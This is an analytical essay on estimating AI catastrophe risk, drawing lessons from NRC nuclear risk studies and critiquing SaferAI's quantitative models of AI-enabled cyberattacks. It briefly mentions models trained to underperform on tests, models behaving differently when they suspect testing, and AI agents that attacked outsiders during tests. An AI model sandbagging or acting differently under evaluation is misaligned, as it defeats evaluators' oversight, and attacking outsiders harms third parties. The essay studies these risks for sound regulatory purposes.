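A regulator that set a limit on the risk each AI model may add would also need a limit on the total. If five developers each release six models a year, and each release is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, the permitted increases add up to 3 percentage points a year. The NRC deals with the same problem by tracking the cumulative effect of changes at a plant, but an AI regulator would have to track the cumulative effect of releases across competing companies.

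In January 2026 Jackson and colleagues proposed a different way to set thresholds for AI-enabled cyber threats, in a separate paper from their work on open problems. They suggested using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities. Each quantity has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the quantities that feed into it. The analyst updates the whole network when new evidence arrives. The paper's example was AI-assisted phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords.

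A small made-up network shows how it works. Analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model greatly helps phishers. If it does, they expect a major attack within a year with probability 30 per cent, and otherwise 5 per cent. The overall chance is

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10 per cent.

They then run a trial in which volunteers receive messages written with the model. A bad result is 80 per cent likely if the model greatly helps phishers and 20 per cent likely if it doesn't. After a bad result, the chance that it greatly helps them is

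(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50 per cent,

and the chance of a major attack rises to 17.5 per cent. If the threshold is 15 per cent, the model has crossed it.

The network turns a test result into a statement about harm, which a capability threshold cannot do, and it shows critics which number to dispute, but it does not make that number more accurate. If the analysts had put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent instead of 30, the same trial would have left the model at 12.5 per cent, under the threshold. No trial with volunteers can determine which figure is right.

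### Whether the threshold should bind

The best reason to make a threshold binding is that people want to change it just when it matters. A developer that has spent a fortune on a model will find good arguments for raising the limit once the model exceeds it. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 explicitly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ministers can put the same pressure on a regulator. If the threshold is in law, anyone who wants to change it has to argue for that publicly. California requires developers to justify changes within 30 days, which is a weaker safeguard because they can make the change first.

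However, a binding limit can require more precision than the estimate has. Suppose the limit is one disaster in 1,000 years and the analysts' median estimate is one in 5,000, with 90 per cent confidence that the true figure is within a factor of 100 either way. If the uncertainty follows the usual log-normal curve, the true frequency has a 28 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, and the mean is about one in 100, ten times the limit. The model would pass if the rule used the median but fail if it used the mean, so the lawyers who wrote the rule would have decided the case by choosing a statistic. The NRC specifies the mean, but its estimates usually have much narrower uncertainty ranges.

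Analysts also face pressure when a number is binding. The owners used optimistic figures for cooling systems even in studies meant only to find weaknesses. An AI developer with a release worth billions of dollars would have much stronger reasons to look for a favourable assumption. Analysts are likely to disagree even when they act in good faith. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the industry once put the risk from the Browns Ferry fire at less than 1 per cent of the NRC's figure.

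Both objections are weaker against a binding duty to act on something testers can measure. A law could require a developer to wait for an independent review before releasing a model that completes a specified attack on a test network. Testers may still disagree about the result, and a developer could train its model to do badly on the test, but nobody has to estimate how many criminals will use the model next year. The regulator could use a risk model to choose the test without including the risk model in the rule.

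### Four uses for a risk estimate

AI risk estimates are already good enough for some rankings. A government deciding whether to spend its next £10 million on hospital networks or on screening orders for synthetic DNA can compare how much each would lower the estimated harm, and check whether the ranking changes under other reasonable assumptions. Under the 1979 condition, which still applies, analysts can compare two kinds of cyberattack with some confidence, but not a cyberattack with a loss of control, because they have incident data for cyberattacks and mostly judgement for loss of control.

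Screening, which means dropping risks that look too small to study, needs more care. Rasmussen's team screened too early, before looking for common causes of failure such as fires. An institute should drop a hazard only if it stays small after analysts assume its safeguards fail together.

Estimates are most useful for triggering a review. A high estimate can justify a closer look even if it turns out to be wrong, because a false alarm takes only some weeks of experts' time. The NRC examines requests that fall near a boundary more intensively. An AI institute could similarly start a review whenever the upper end of an estimate's range exceeds the government's tolerance, even if the median is far below it.

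Estimates need to be most reliable when regulators use them for licensing, because a low figure would allow a release that may be impossible to reverse once others have copied the model. The NRC does not decide even a change to one generator's repair schedule on a risk estimate alone, although it has decades of failure data, an agreed standard for the studies, and engineers who can check them. AI regulators have none of these yet. They could reasonably hold back a model because a well-supported estimate is too high, but they should never approve one solely because an estimate is low. The developer would also have to show that its safeguards do not all depend on the same assumption and that somebody can withdraw or restrict the model if the estimate is wrong.

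## National studies decades apart and AI models weeks apart

Risk estimates go out of date, but many years passed before anyone replaced the national reactor studies. The Reactor Safety Study took about three years, from summer 1972 to October 1975. The next national study came out 15 years later, in December 1990, after two drafts and two rounds of review. The State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) followed 22 years after that, in November 2012.

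SOARCA did not replace the 1990 study, because it did not add up the risk from every kind of accident. NRC's *Full-Scope Site Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (2013) noted that the agency had not sponsored a complete study for more than two decades. (A "Level 3" study follows an accident through to the harm it does to the public.) The NRC had begun work on a successor after a decision by its commissioners in 2011. According to NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, the new study was also meant to cover accidents at several reactors on one site, accidents during shutdown, and stored fuel. A draft volume issued in April 2022 still described the plant as it was in 2012.

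Such delays are tolerable for reactors. Surry and Peach Bottom, the two plants in the 1975 study, were still running when SOARCA analyzed them again 37 years later.

### Why the NRC recalculated the consequences

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC examined what terrorists could do to a reactor. According to the NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report*, this work confirmed an old suspicion that some earlier studies had made such pessimistic assumptions that their predictions were of little use for understanding a likely accident.

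The main target was a 1982 study that Sandia had prepared to help the NRC decide where to allow future reactors. Sandia applied the same five releases of radioactive material to 91 sites, whatever the design of the plant. In the worst of the five, the core suffered severe damage and the plant lost all its safety systems and its containment after an hour and a half.

Plants had changed a good deal since then. Operators trained on full-scale simulators of their own control rooms. Under new emergency procedures, they could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first identifying the accident. After 2001 the NRC made owners acquire portable pumps and power supplies. Other changes could increase risk, since many owners now ran their reactors at higher power and kept fuel in the core for longer. In April 2006 the commissioners told the NRC staff to count the benefits of the new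 procedures and equipment.

The project began in 2007. Staff visited both plants and talked senior operators through each accident to find out what they would do and how long it would take. Staff then put these timelines into a computer model of the melting core and fed its results into a second model of weather, evacuation and radiation doses.

| | Worst release in the 1982 study | SOARCA, assuming nobody uses the new portable equipment |
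|---|---|---|
| Release begins | After 1.5 hours | After 3.5 to 45 hours |
| Share of the core's iodine released | 45 per cent | Mostly 0.5 to 2 per cent, but 16 per cent in one accident |
| Share of the core's caesium released | 67 per cent | Mostly 0.5 to 2 per cent |
| Early deaths | 92 at Peach Bottom, 45 at Surry | Essentially none |

The comparison exaggerates the progress because the 1982 figures come from a deliberately extreme case. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards made this point while the work was under way. In *ACRS Recommendations on SOARCA*, an email relaying the committee's view, Nourbakhsh (2008) wrote that specialists had long considered the 1982 results too pessimistic and the 1990 study more realistic. The committee also thought an update was timely because the 1990 study relied on what researchers knew in the 1980s.

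SOARCA's detailed modelling did overturn one older belief, that a steam generator tube bursting during a long power cut would cause a large, early release. At a plant like Surry, hot gas can burst one of these thin tubes and give radioactive material a route around the containment. The new calculation showed that a bigger pipe inside the containment would break soon afterwards, so most of the material would stay in the building. The NRC did not know whether this held for every pressurised-water reactor.

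### What the frequency cut-off gained and lost

SOARCA's analysts could not model thousands of accident sequences in this much detail, so they grouped similar sequences, added up the frequencies in each group, and kept groups with a core damage frequency of at least one in a million per reactor-year. They lowered the cut-off to one in 10 million for groups in which the containment would fail early or the release would bypass it. The NRC's *SOARCA Process, Step 1* justifies selecting groups by core damage frequency by explaining that a large release requires damaged fuel.

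That left two kinds of power failure at both plants and two bypass accidents at Surry. One was a burst pipe outside the containment, the danger Rasmussen's team had found behind Surry's two valves. Its estimated frequency was now 3 in 100 million per reactor-year, more than 100 times lower than in 1975. This was below the cut-off, but the analysts kept the accident because the 1990 study had ranked it among the main sources of risk.

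The advisory committee opposed the cut-off. For example, an accident that happens twice in a million reactor-years and kills 50 people contributes 0.0001 expected deaths per reactor-year, while one that happens once in 20 million reactor-years and kills 5,000 contributes 0.00025. Even the lower cut-off would discard the rarer accident, although it contributes more expected deaths. Nourbakhsh added that complete studies had found many such accidents, that they did not all start with a bypassed containment, and that their combined share of the risk could grow dramatically as analysts lowered the cut-off. The committee wanted a full study of both plants first, so that the NRC could see which accidents it could safely drop.

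The NRC staff answered that SOARCA "was not meant to be a risk study". That is a fair defence of a project about how accidents unfold, but the final report also compared its results with the 1986 safety goal for cancer, which limits the total risk from a plant. Surry's most dangerous scenario gave a person living within ten miles a yearly risk of fatal cancer of about 7 in 10 billion. The goal is 2 in a million, so it would take nearly 3,000 scenarios of that size to reach the limit. The comparison is therefore fairly reliable for accidents like those in the study, but much less so for the ones SOARCA excluded: accidents at several reactors at once, accidents during shutdown, earthquakes strong enough to break the containment, fires or leaks in the pools of spent fuel, and deliberate attacks. SOARCA also left out contaminated land and economic losses.

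The NRC also did not estimate how likely operators were to succeed with the portable equipment. It analysed each accident once with the equipment working and once without it. When the equipment worked, most of the accidents did not damage the core. Readers could see how much the equipment might help, but without a probability of success, nobody could combine the two cases into one expected result.

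In March 2011, when outside experts had nearly finished reviewing SOARCA, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan and three reactors melted down. SOARCA had analyzed the right kind of accident. A long power failure was the most frequent scenario at both of its plants, and Peach Bottom's design resembles Fukushima's. But it had analyzed only one reactor at a time. The NRC report mentions that owners had provided the portable equipment for each site, not each reactor, though some planned to buy more. If both reactors at Surry had lost power, their operators might have had to share this equipment, just as they would have had to share an emergency generator in 1975.

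SOARCA took more than five years to cover two plants and about half a dozen scenarios. Its narrow scope bought detail but no speed.

### The risk models that the NRC keeps current

Between national studies, the NRC tracks whether plants are becoming more dangerous with its own probabilistic risk model of each plant, which describes the plant's systems and how they affect one another. Owners maintain models too. A 2007 NRC rule required holders of a newer type of licence to upgrade theirs every four years. A 2004 rule required owners to review their model at least every second refuelling if they used it to relax the treatment of minor equipment.

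Since 1979, the NRC has also scored real events as accident precursors, as Harold Lewis's Review Group recommended. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two kinds of score. For an event such as a power cut, analysts calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage. For a faulty component, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

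The imaginary plant with two generators and a steam-driven pump shows the arithmetic. After a power cut, the chance of a melt is 0.001 × 0.05, or 50 in a million. If one generator is broken for 94 days before anybody notices, the fault adds

(103 − 5) × 94/365 = 25 in a million.

The NRC's usual threshold for a precursor is one in a million, so both would count.

Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, started with 165 event reports from plant owners, and a first screening eliminated 141. Analysts examined the other 24 closely and identified nine as precursors. Inspectors had found a tenth that no owner had reported. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten years since the programme began, and two events accounted for about 65 per cent of the combined risk. Hunter also counted 16 precursors involving emergency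 generators in three years, which equalled the record. That may be chance, since the ten-year figures show no significant trend, but the NRC can investigate it without waiting for a national study. The next edition, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (NRC, 2026), came out in June 2026.

A score's accuracy depends on the tree used to calculate it. If the analysts have overlooked a shared fuel tank, they will also underrate an event in which the fuel is bad. Events that fit no existing branch are therefore especially valuable. Hunter reported that ten years of precursors had revealed no new ways for components to fail.

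### Three years at the pace of AI releases

When Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A study as long as Rasmussen's takes 156 weeks. At Google's autumn pace, the company would release

156 × 4/7 = 89 models

before the study of one of them appeared. Seven busy weeks may not be typical, and some releases are cheaper variants that add little danger. But even if only one release in ten were a real advance, the study would describe a product nine generations old.

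The Reactor Safety Study's uncertainty band was a factor of five either way. AI risk could outgrow a band that wide during a three-year study. As an illustration, if the risk of a serious cyberattack rose in proportion to the length of the tasks that models can complete, and that length doubled every five to eight months, the risk would grow fivefold in 12 to 19 months. An estimate based on data from the start of the study would then be too low by more than a factor of five before the study was half finished, or soon afterwards.

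The UK's AI Security Institute publishes far more often than the NRC produces national studies. It listed about 40 posts for the first ten months of 2026, roughly one a week, though only a handful give test results for a single named model. It synthesizes its results less often. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on two years of testing, and the institute had listed no second edition by late October 2026. By May 2026, however, it had reported that the doubling time for cyber tasks in the Trends Report had shortened. It could correct that number within five months because it was already running the tests. Any catastrophe estimate that used the number would have needed correcting at the same time, by someone who knew where it entered the calculation.

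### Triggers for an update

The 22 experts at the AI risk workshop could not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they broadly agreed that new evidence should prompt an update and that fixed dates alone were not enough. Jackson and colleagues list four plausible triggers: a significantly more capable model, a new kind of attack campaign, new capability test results, and the failure of a core assumption. An annual schedule could leave an estimate wrong for most of a year when AI is advancing quickly, and waste scarce experts' time when little has changed.

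"Significantly more capable" needs a definition, or the institute will argue about it after every release. A natural rule is to rerun the risk model with the new test results and order a full review if the estimate has risen by, say, half since the last review. If every release raises the risk by 10 per cent, this rule would trigger a review at the fifth release. Comparing each release only with the previous one would never trigger a review, even though ten releases would multiply the risk by 2.6.

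Somebody also has to notice that an assumption has failed. The workshop's proposal was a register that lists every assumption in the model with its evidence and the analysts' confidence in it. Maintainers would check it against threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI services. A made-up register for cyberattacks on hospitals might include these entries:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | What reopens it |
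|---|---|---|---|
| The model completes 30 per cent of attempted break-ins | The institute's tests | High for this model | Any new release |
| Criminals make 200 attempts a year | Police and insurance records | Low | A new attack campaign |
| Hospital defences miss one break-in in ten | Exercises at twelve hospitals | Medium | Defenders adopt new tools |
| The developer can ban an attacker's account | The developer's reports | High | An equally able model that anyone can download |

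Rasmussen's team could have used such a register, because an assumption without a recorded source is hard to recheck.

The institute should still recheck the whole register at least once a year, even if no trigger has prompted a review. Attackers and defenders adapt gradually, so last year's figure may become wrong without any single event marking the change. Workshop participants also worried that risk modelling and AI testing had too little money and staff to keep up, and a team in that position will miss some triggers.

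### A slow model with fast inputs

The reactor record suggests dividing the work into two parts. The first, which would change slowly, would describe how harm happens: who attacks, which steps they need, which defences can stop them, and how much damage follows. Outside reviewers would examine this part thoroughly. The second would contain the numbers that change with each AI model. The institute would replace those numbers within days of testing a release, following a procedure the reviewers had already approved.

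The NRC did something similar in its latest full study. Its staff kept the description of the plant as of 2012 but recalculated the results to include newer emergency equipment and revised assumptions. This brought the results closer to the present without redoing ten years of work.

With the register's figures, and one undetected break-in in 20 causing a serious outage, the hospital model gives

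200 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.3 serious outages a year.

If a new release completes 45 per cent of break-ins, the estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.45, a 50 per cent increase that is just enough to trigger a review. An analyst could do this calculation in an afternoon.

Most real risk models would have more steps, and the institute would have to update them together. Jackson and colleagues expect capabilities to improve together, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. If a break-in has five stages and a new AI model raises the success rate at each from 60 to 75 per cent, the chance of completing all five rises from 8 to 24 per cent. An institute that had time to retest only one stage would report 10 per cent.

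The fast layer also depends on the institute having access to each new model. If a developer releases a model without giving the institute access first, the register should mark the old figure as expired, because showing no current figure is less misleading than showing an outdated one.

### When a new capability changes the structure

This arrangement fails when a release changes how harm happens. In the hospital model, criminals make 200 attempts a year because each one needs a skilled person to supervise it. If a new AI model can run attacks unattended, they might make 20,000. The institute would update the success rate to 45 per cent after its tests, but the hospital model would still give 0.45 outages a year when the real figure would be 45. The reviewers approved the arithmetic, but the limit on attempts was an assumption about people, which tests of the AI system do not check.

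A risk model can also lose a branch, because account bans and filters protect hospitals only while attackers need the developer's service. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that recent open models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A risk model that relied on the developer's safeguards might therefore need a different structure within months, even if every safeguard still worked as well as before.

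Reactor analysts faced the same problem over a longer period. In its 1990 study, the NRC listed pump-seal failures and links between systems among the dangers that analysts had understood less well in 1975. If it had only updated the failure rates in the 1975 trees, it would have missed the seal accident at Zion, and its estimate for that plant would have been about seven times too low despite the newer data.

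An institute can watch for this by comparing the model's predictions with events. If the model predicts 0.3 serious outages a year and three happen in one year, the model is probably wrong, because the chance of three or more would be only about 0.4 per cent if it were right. Catastrophes are too rare for this check, but blocked or failed attacks may be common enough. The institute can also try to place every reported incident on a branch of the model's tree, as the NRC's precursor analysts do. The AI agents that attacked outsiders during tests in July 2026 would not have fitted a model in which every attack began with a criminal. One such incident, even a harmless one, should be enough for the institute to reconsider the model's structure.

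The institute should then withdraw the affected figure until it has revised the slow layer, and say which part of the model failed. The revision could not take five years, as the NRC's SOARCA study did. The institute would need a permanent team, reviewers under contract who can examine one changed branch within weeks, and a model small enough for them to do so.

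## Nine quantitative models of AI-enabled cyber attacks

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published the closest AI counterpart yet to the Reactor Safety Study. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyber attack, with and without help from AI. The team hopes the work will be a first step, like those from which nuclear and aviation safety developed over decades. It advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

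The method has six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into factors, and estimate the factors for a world without AI. They then pick test scores that indicate what an AI model can do, ask experts how a model with those scores would change each factor, and combine the answers by simulation. The team had already tried linking a single test to a single factor in a pilot study. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which reported the pilot, argued that AI risk has too little history to analyse without expert judgement, and cited the NRC's use of experts as a precedent.

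### Scenarios and factors

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The team's categories allowed 560 combinations. The team dropped those that seemed unrealistic, had rarely happened or nearly duplicated another, and those in which AI would probably make little difference. It settled on nine scenarios with advice from four cyber specialists. The attackers range from lone amateurs to the best cyber units of major states.

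In every scenario, yearly damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The team measures all harm in dollars, so it does not count deaths separately. It splits the probability of success into steps, using a public catalogue of 14 attacker objectives. It leaves out a step if an attack can succeed without it or if another step already covers the same failure.

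When a model divides an attack into finer steps, each step is easier to match to a test, and the model shows where defenders could stop the attack. But Murray and colleagues concede that the analyst then has to pick particular routes and so misses others that an expert might have allowed for in a broader estimate. Some critics would rather ask experts to estimate the total damage directly.

### The estimate without AI

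The results paper gives its full working for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses by criminal groups of about ten people. Nine steps in the attack can fail. The analysts' best estimates for them, without AI, give a probability of success of

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.064,

or about one attempt in 16. With ten groups, 200 attempts each and damage of $0.8 million per success, the yearly total is

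10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million.

There is little evidence behind these numbers, because criminals do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. The analysts had three estimates of how many attempts a group makes each year: 150 based on the amount of work ten people can handle, 350 based on the number of successes per criminal, and 400 based on the income a group needs to keep going. They chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

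Because the analysts wrote all this down, an outsider can find a problem with it. The second and third estimates assume that about one attempt in ten succeeds, but the finished risk model uses 6.4 per cent. With that figure, the two estimates become roughly 550 and 625, both above the top of the range. Choosing 400 attempts instead of 200 would have doubled the total damage.

The team checked whether the total was plausible. Its estimate, scaled up to the roughly 3,000 people in this line of crime, implies about $600 million a year in ransom payments, compared with an industry count of $813 million for 2024. This is reassuring about the product of the factors, but the check could not reveal two errors that cancel out, such as underestimating the number of attempts and overestimating the success rate.

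Murray and colleagues also tested one of their reviewers. They gave him twelve probabilities to check, after deliberately falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. Few studies test their reviewers, but this test was small. A reviewer who notices only 37 per cent of errors would have a 5 per cent chance of catching all three.

### Adding AI to the estimate

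To link the factors to AI, the team looked at two dozen cyber benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. AI models could not yet solve every task in either one, and the team could rank the tasks by difficulty.

In each question, experts then estimated the value of one factor, assuming that attackers had full use of an AI model that could reliably solve every task up to a specified one. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

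The team approached 43 cyber specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They made their estimates alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, and then estimated again. A single scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each person, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. This could take a month part-time, so the nine specialists covered only ransomware attacks on small businesses.

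For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cyber specialists, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. The team also used these simulated experts on the small-business scenario to compare their answers with those of the human experts.

The final step is a simulation like the one in the Reactor Safety Study, except that the computer first picks one expert at random and then draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. The team repeated this 100,000 times.

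### What the simulation found

These are the simulated experts' figures for ransomware against small businesses, next to the analysts' figures for a world without AI. The ranges in brackets should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time.

| | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
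| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.8m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.5m) |
| Total damage per year | $102m | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

The $102 million and $103 million in the bottom row are not directly comparable, because the first is a product of best guesses and the second is the most likely value in a simulation with a tail that runs past a billion dollars. Comparing them would wrongly suggest that the AI of late 2025 added almost nothing. Readers of the 1975 study made a similar mistake when they took its medians for means. Multiplying the most likely values in every column gives totals of about $100 million, $260 million and $590 million. Most of the first increase comes from the probability of success, which rises from 6.4 to about 11 per cent.

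Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of late 2025. The largest proportional rise was in phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors explained most of the increase in every scenario, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. The team had picked scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so the seven increases are weak evidence about cyber crime as a whole.

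In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools could slow down or mislead a capable attacker. Murray and colleagues give a second cause. Some baseline ranges were very lopsided, with a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts tended to return narrower, more symmetrical ranges.

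The effect can be large. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team calculates the average as

(lowest + 4 × likeliest + highest) / 6.

If the baseline runs from 5 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, the average is (5 + 4 × 10 + 100) / 6, or about 24. If a simulated expert narrows the range to between 5 and 15 but keeps the same most likely value, the average drops to 10. The expected damage falls by more than half even though the best guess hasn't changed. Until the team corrects for this, the two decreases are poor evidence that AI hinders anyone.

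### Human and simulated experts

On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by less than 6 per cent on average, but their estimates of quantities were often much lower, by up to 70 per cent. These differences multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage are each 70 per cent too low, the total is too low by a factor of 37. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

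The human experts were not necessarily right. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts who strayed far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as they should if they take their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation averaged only 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. A few very high estimates also pulled the human average above the middle half of the simulated outcomes.

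The simulated experts sometimes made the mistake of predicting less damage from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though the question stated that it could solve all the easier ones too. They also disagreed with each other less than the people did, perhaps because all five were the same AI model. In eight of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts produced the estimates of AI's effect, and one human specialist screened them. The specialist could catch a wild answer, but could easily miss estimates that look plausible and are all somewhat too low. In the small-business scenario, where people also made estimates, theirs differed greatly from those of the simulated experts.

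### When the steps succeed or fail together

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can give a very misleading answer if the steps are related. Suppose an attack has five steps that each succeed 30 per cent of the time. If they are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

0.3⁵ = 0.0024,

or about one time in 400. If they stand or fall together, it succeeds 30 per cent of the time, which is more than 120 times as often.

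Success at one stage of an AI-enabled attack is probably far from independent of success at the others, because a model's abilities tend to improve together and most stages require the same ones, such as programming and planning. The target's weaknesses add to this dependence, since a company that is slow to patch its software probably also monitors its network poorly.

Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, write that the assumption of independence is "rarely justified". They say analysts keep making it because experts would otherwise have to estimate the relationship between each pair of parameters that might be related, with hardly any data, and the extra uncertainty might outweigh the benefit. A risk model with five parameters has ten such pairs, and one with ten parameters has 45.

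Murray and colleagues partly solve this problem by asking for the probability of each step given that the previous step succeeded and that the AI model has a certain score. In the example, an expert who knew that the five steps either all succeed or all fail would answer 0.3 for the first step and 1 for each of the others. The product would correctly be 0.3, and nobody would have to average two extreme assumptions the way Rasmussen's team did for its control rods. But this works only if the experts remember the condition through 50 sets of estimates, and the specialist who overlooked the baseline shows how easily they can forget it.

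The conditions also do less to connect the uncertainties about the steps. Suppose analysts think a new AI model is equally likely to give each of the five steps a 30 or a 60 per cent chance of success. If the uncertainty about each step is separate, the average probability that the whole attack succeeds is 0.45⁵, or 1.8 per cent, and there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five steps are at the higher value. If all five depend on one unknown, the model's general ability, the attack has either a 0.24 or a 7.8 per cent chance of success. The average is then 4 per cent, more than twice as high, and the chance that all five steps are at the higher value rises to one in two.

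SaferAI's simulation falls between these two cases. It takes all its values from one expert at a time, so a pessimist's answers are used together. But it draws each factor separately from that expert's ranges, which makes the band too narrow if the expert has misjudged AI in general. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not model the link between the probability of success and the number of attackers, although an easier crime will probably attract more criminals.

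### What the benchmark scores leave out

The team had to discard much of the information in a BountyBench result to turn it into an input. The best AI model for which it had results found 5 of the 47 flaws, with three tries at each. Ranked from easiest to hardest, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The team added the ranks to get 113, then looked for the longest run of flaws, starting from the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than 113. That run was 14 flaws long, because 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105. The risk model therefore treats this AI model as one that finds the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder, although it missed 12 of those 14 and found three much harder ones.

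The setting for the human experts, who had worked with fewer tasks, is also inconsistent. Murray and colleagues chose a task that they rank 13th in the text but 16th in a table. If the table is right, under their own rule they should have chosen the next easier task on the experts' list, which ranks third. The human estimates for "current" AI would then describe a more capable AI model than the rule allows.

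Benchmarks also become less useful as AI models improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 per cent of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, solved about 55 per cent of the tasks its developer ran. The team chose both benchmarks because AI models still failed much of them. Once AI models solve nearly every task, the risk model cannot distinguish one that barely solves them from one that is far more capable, so its estimate stops rising even though the danger may continue to grow. By December 2026 the leading AI models were several generations newer, so the last column of the results probably describes them better than the column for late 2025.

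Some factors have no suitable test. Neither benchmark measures how well an AI model can deceive people, yet phishing had the largest increase of the nine scenarios. The team used Cybench for the outcome of ransom negotiations because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but conceded that the fit was poor. Jackson and colleagues regard expert judgement in such cases as partly a substitute for tests that nobody has designed yet, and participants in their workshop wanted benchmarks made for particular risk scenarios.

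AI models that suspect they are being tested may also behave differently, which makes their scores a less reliable guide to what they do in use. Testers can miss abilities for simpler reasons, such as too little time or poor instructions. Either problem would make the estimates in all nine risk models too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect this common cause to matter more than any other uncertain input once they include it, but their published estimates assume that the scores are accurate.

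### The standards of the nuclear reviewers

SaferAI's small-business scenario is far easier to trace than the calculations that frustrated the Review Group in 1978. Readers can reproduce the $102 million with a calculator, see who supplied each number and why, and find the mismatch in the attempts. The paper does not include the same working for the other eight scenarios, so readers have to take more of their results on trust.

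The uncertainty bands are wide. For small businesses and the AI of late 2025, the top of the band is about 200 times the bottom, compared with 25 times in the 1975 study. The ratio falls to about 96 for AI that solves both benchmarks, even though nobody had seen such AI when the team made the estimates. The human experts became less certain as the imagined AI improved, which makes more sense. A band from simulated experts also leaves out the chance that the human experts were closer to the truth.

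The bands leave out other uncertainties. The experts gave ranges for average damage, but people tend to picture a typical attack when they estimate an average. If 99 attacks cost $0.5 million each and the hundredth costs $500 million, the average is about $5.5 million, eleven times the typical cost. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately. The bands also make no allowance for routes to success that the risk model does not contain. Murray and colleagues say analysts would normally add a small probability for these.

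Both omissions make the estimates too low. The team also assumes that attackers can always get round an AI developer's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their methods in response, and these two simplifications probably raise the estimates. If safeguards kept half of the attackers from using AI, for instance, the added damage might be about half as large. Murray and colleagues reply that determined attackers can currently get access to most AI capabilities and that defenders usually adopt new tools more slowly than attackers do. Both replies are reasonable for 2025, but either could stop being true within a few years. As with the Reactor Safety Study, nobody can yet say whether the total is too high or too low.

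The executive summary is more careful than the abstract. It reports that risk rose in seven of nine scenarios and that people estimated only one of them, and it warns readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers. The abstract claims "systematic uplift in attack efficacy, speed, and target reach", but the team found no clear sign that AI helps ransomware groups move from small targets to large ones, and only mixed signs for attacks on infrastructure. The abstract of the methods paper calls the method "validated through extensive application" to cyber attacks. Nine applications show only that the method is usable, and the same paper later lists comparison with real outcomes as work still to do.

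Murray and colleagues suggest that the results are already useful for setting priorities. That is fair for comparisons within one scenario, such as which step most often stops an attacker, because many of the errors affect all the steps alike. Rankings between scenarios are less reliable, because narrowing lopsided ranges lowers some totals much more than others, and the benchmarks fit some kinds of attack better.

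Murray and colleagues propose ways to test whether they are wrong. They want to register predictions before experiments in which people attempt cyber tasks with and without AI. They also expect security firms to be able to check some forecasts against real attacks. They write that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses barely change, that would be strong evidence against the model.

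One of the risk models predicts that once AI models solve BountyBench, each ransomware group will launch substantially more attacks, enough for security firms to notice. The simulated experts' figures for small businesses rise by only a quarter, from 200 attempts a year to 250. A count of real attempts could show which estimates were closer, although better defences or a police crackdown could hide the effect.

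## Direct expert estimates of AI catastrophe, and the case for breaking them into parts

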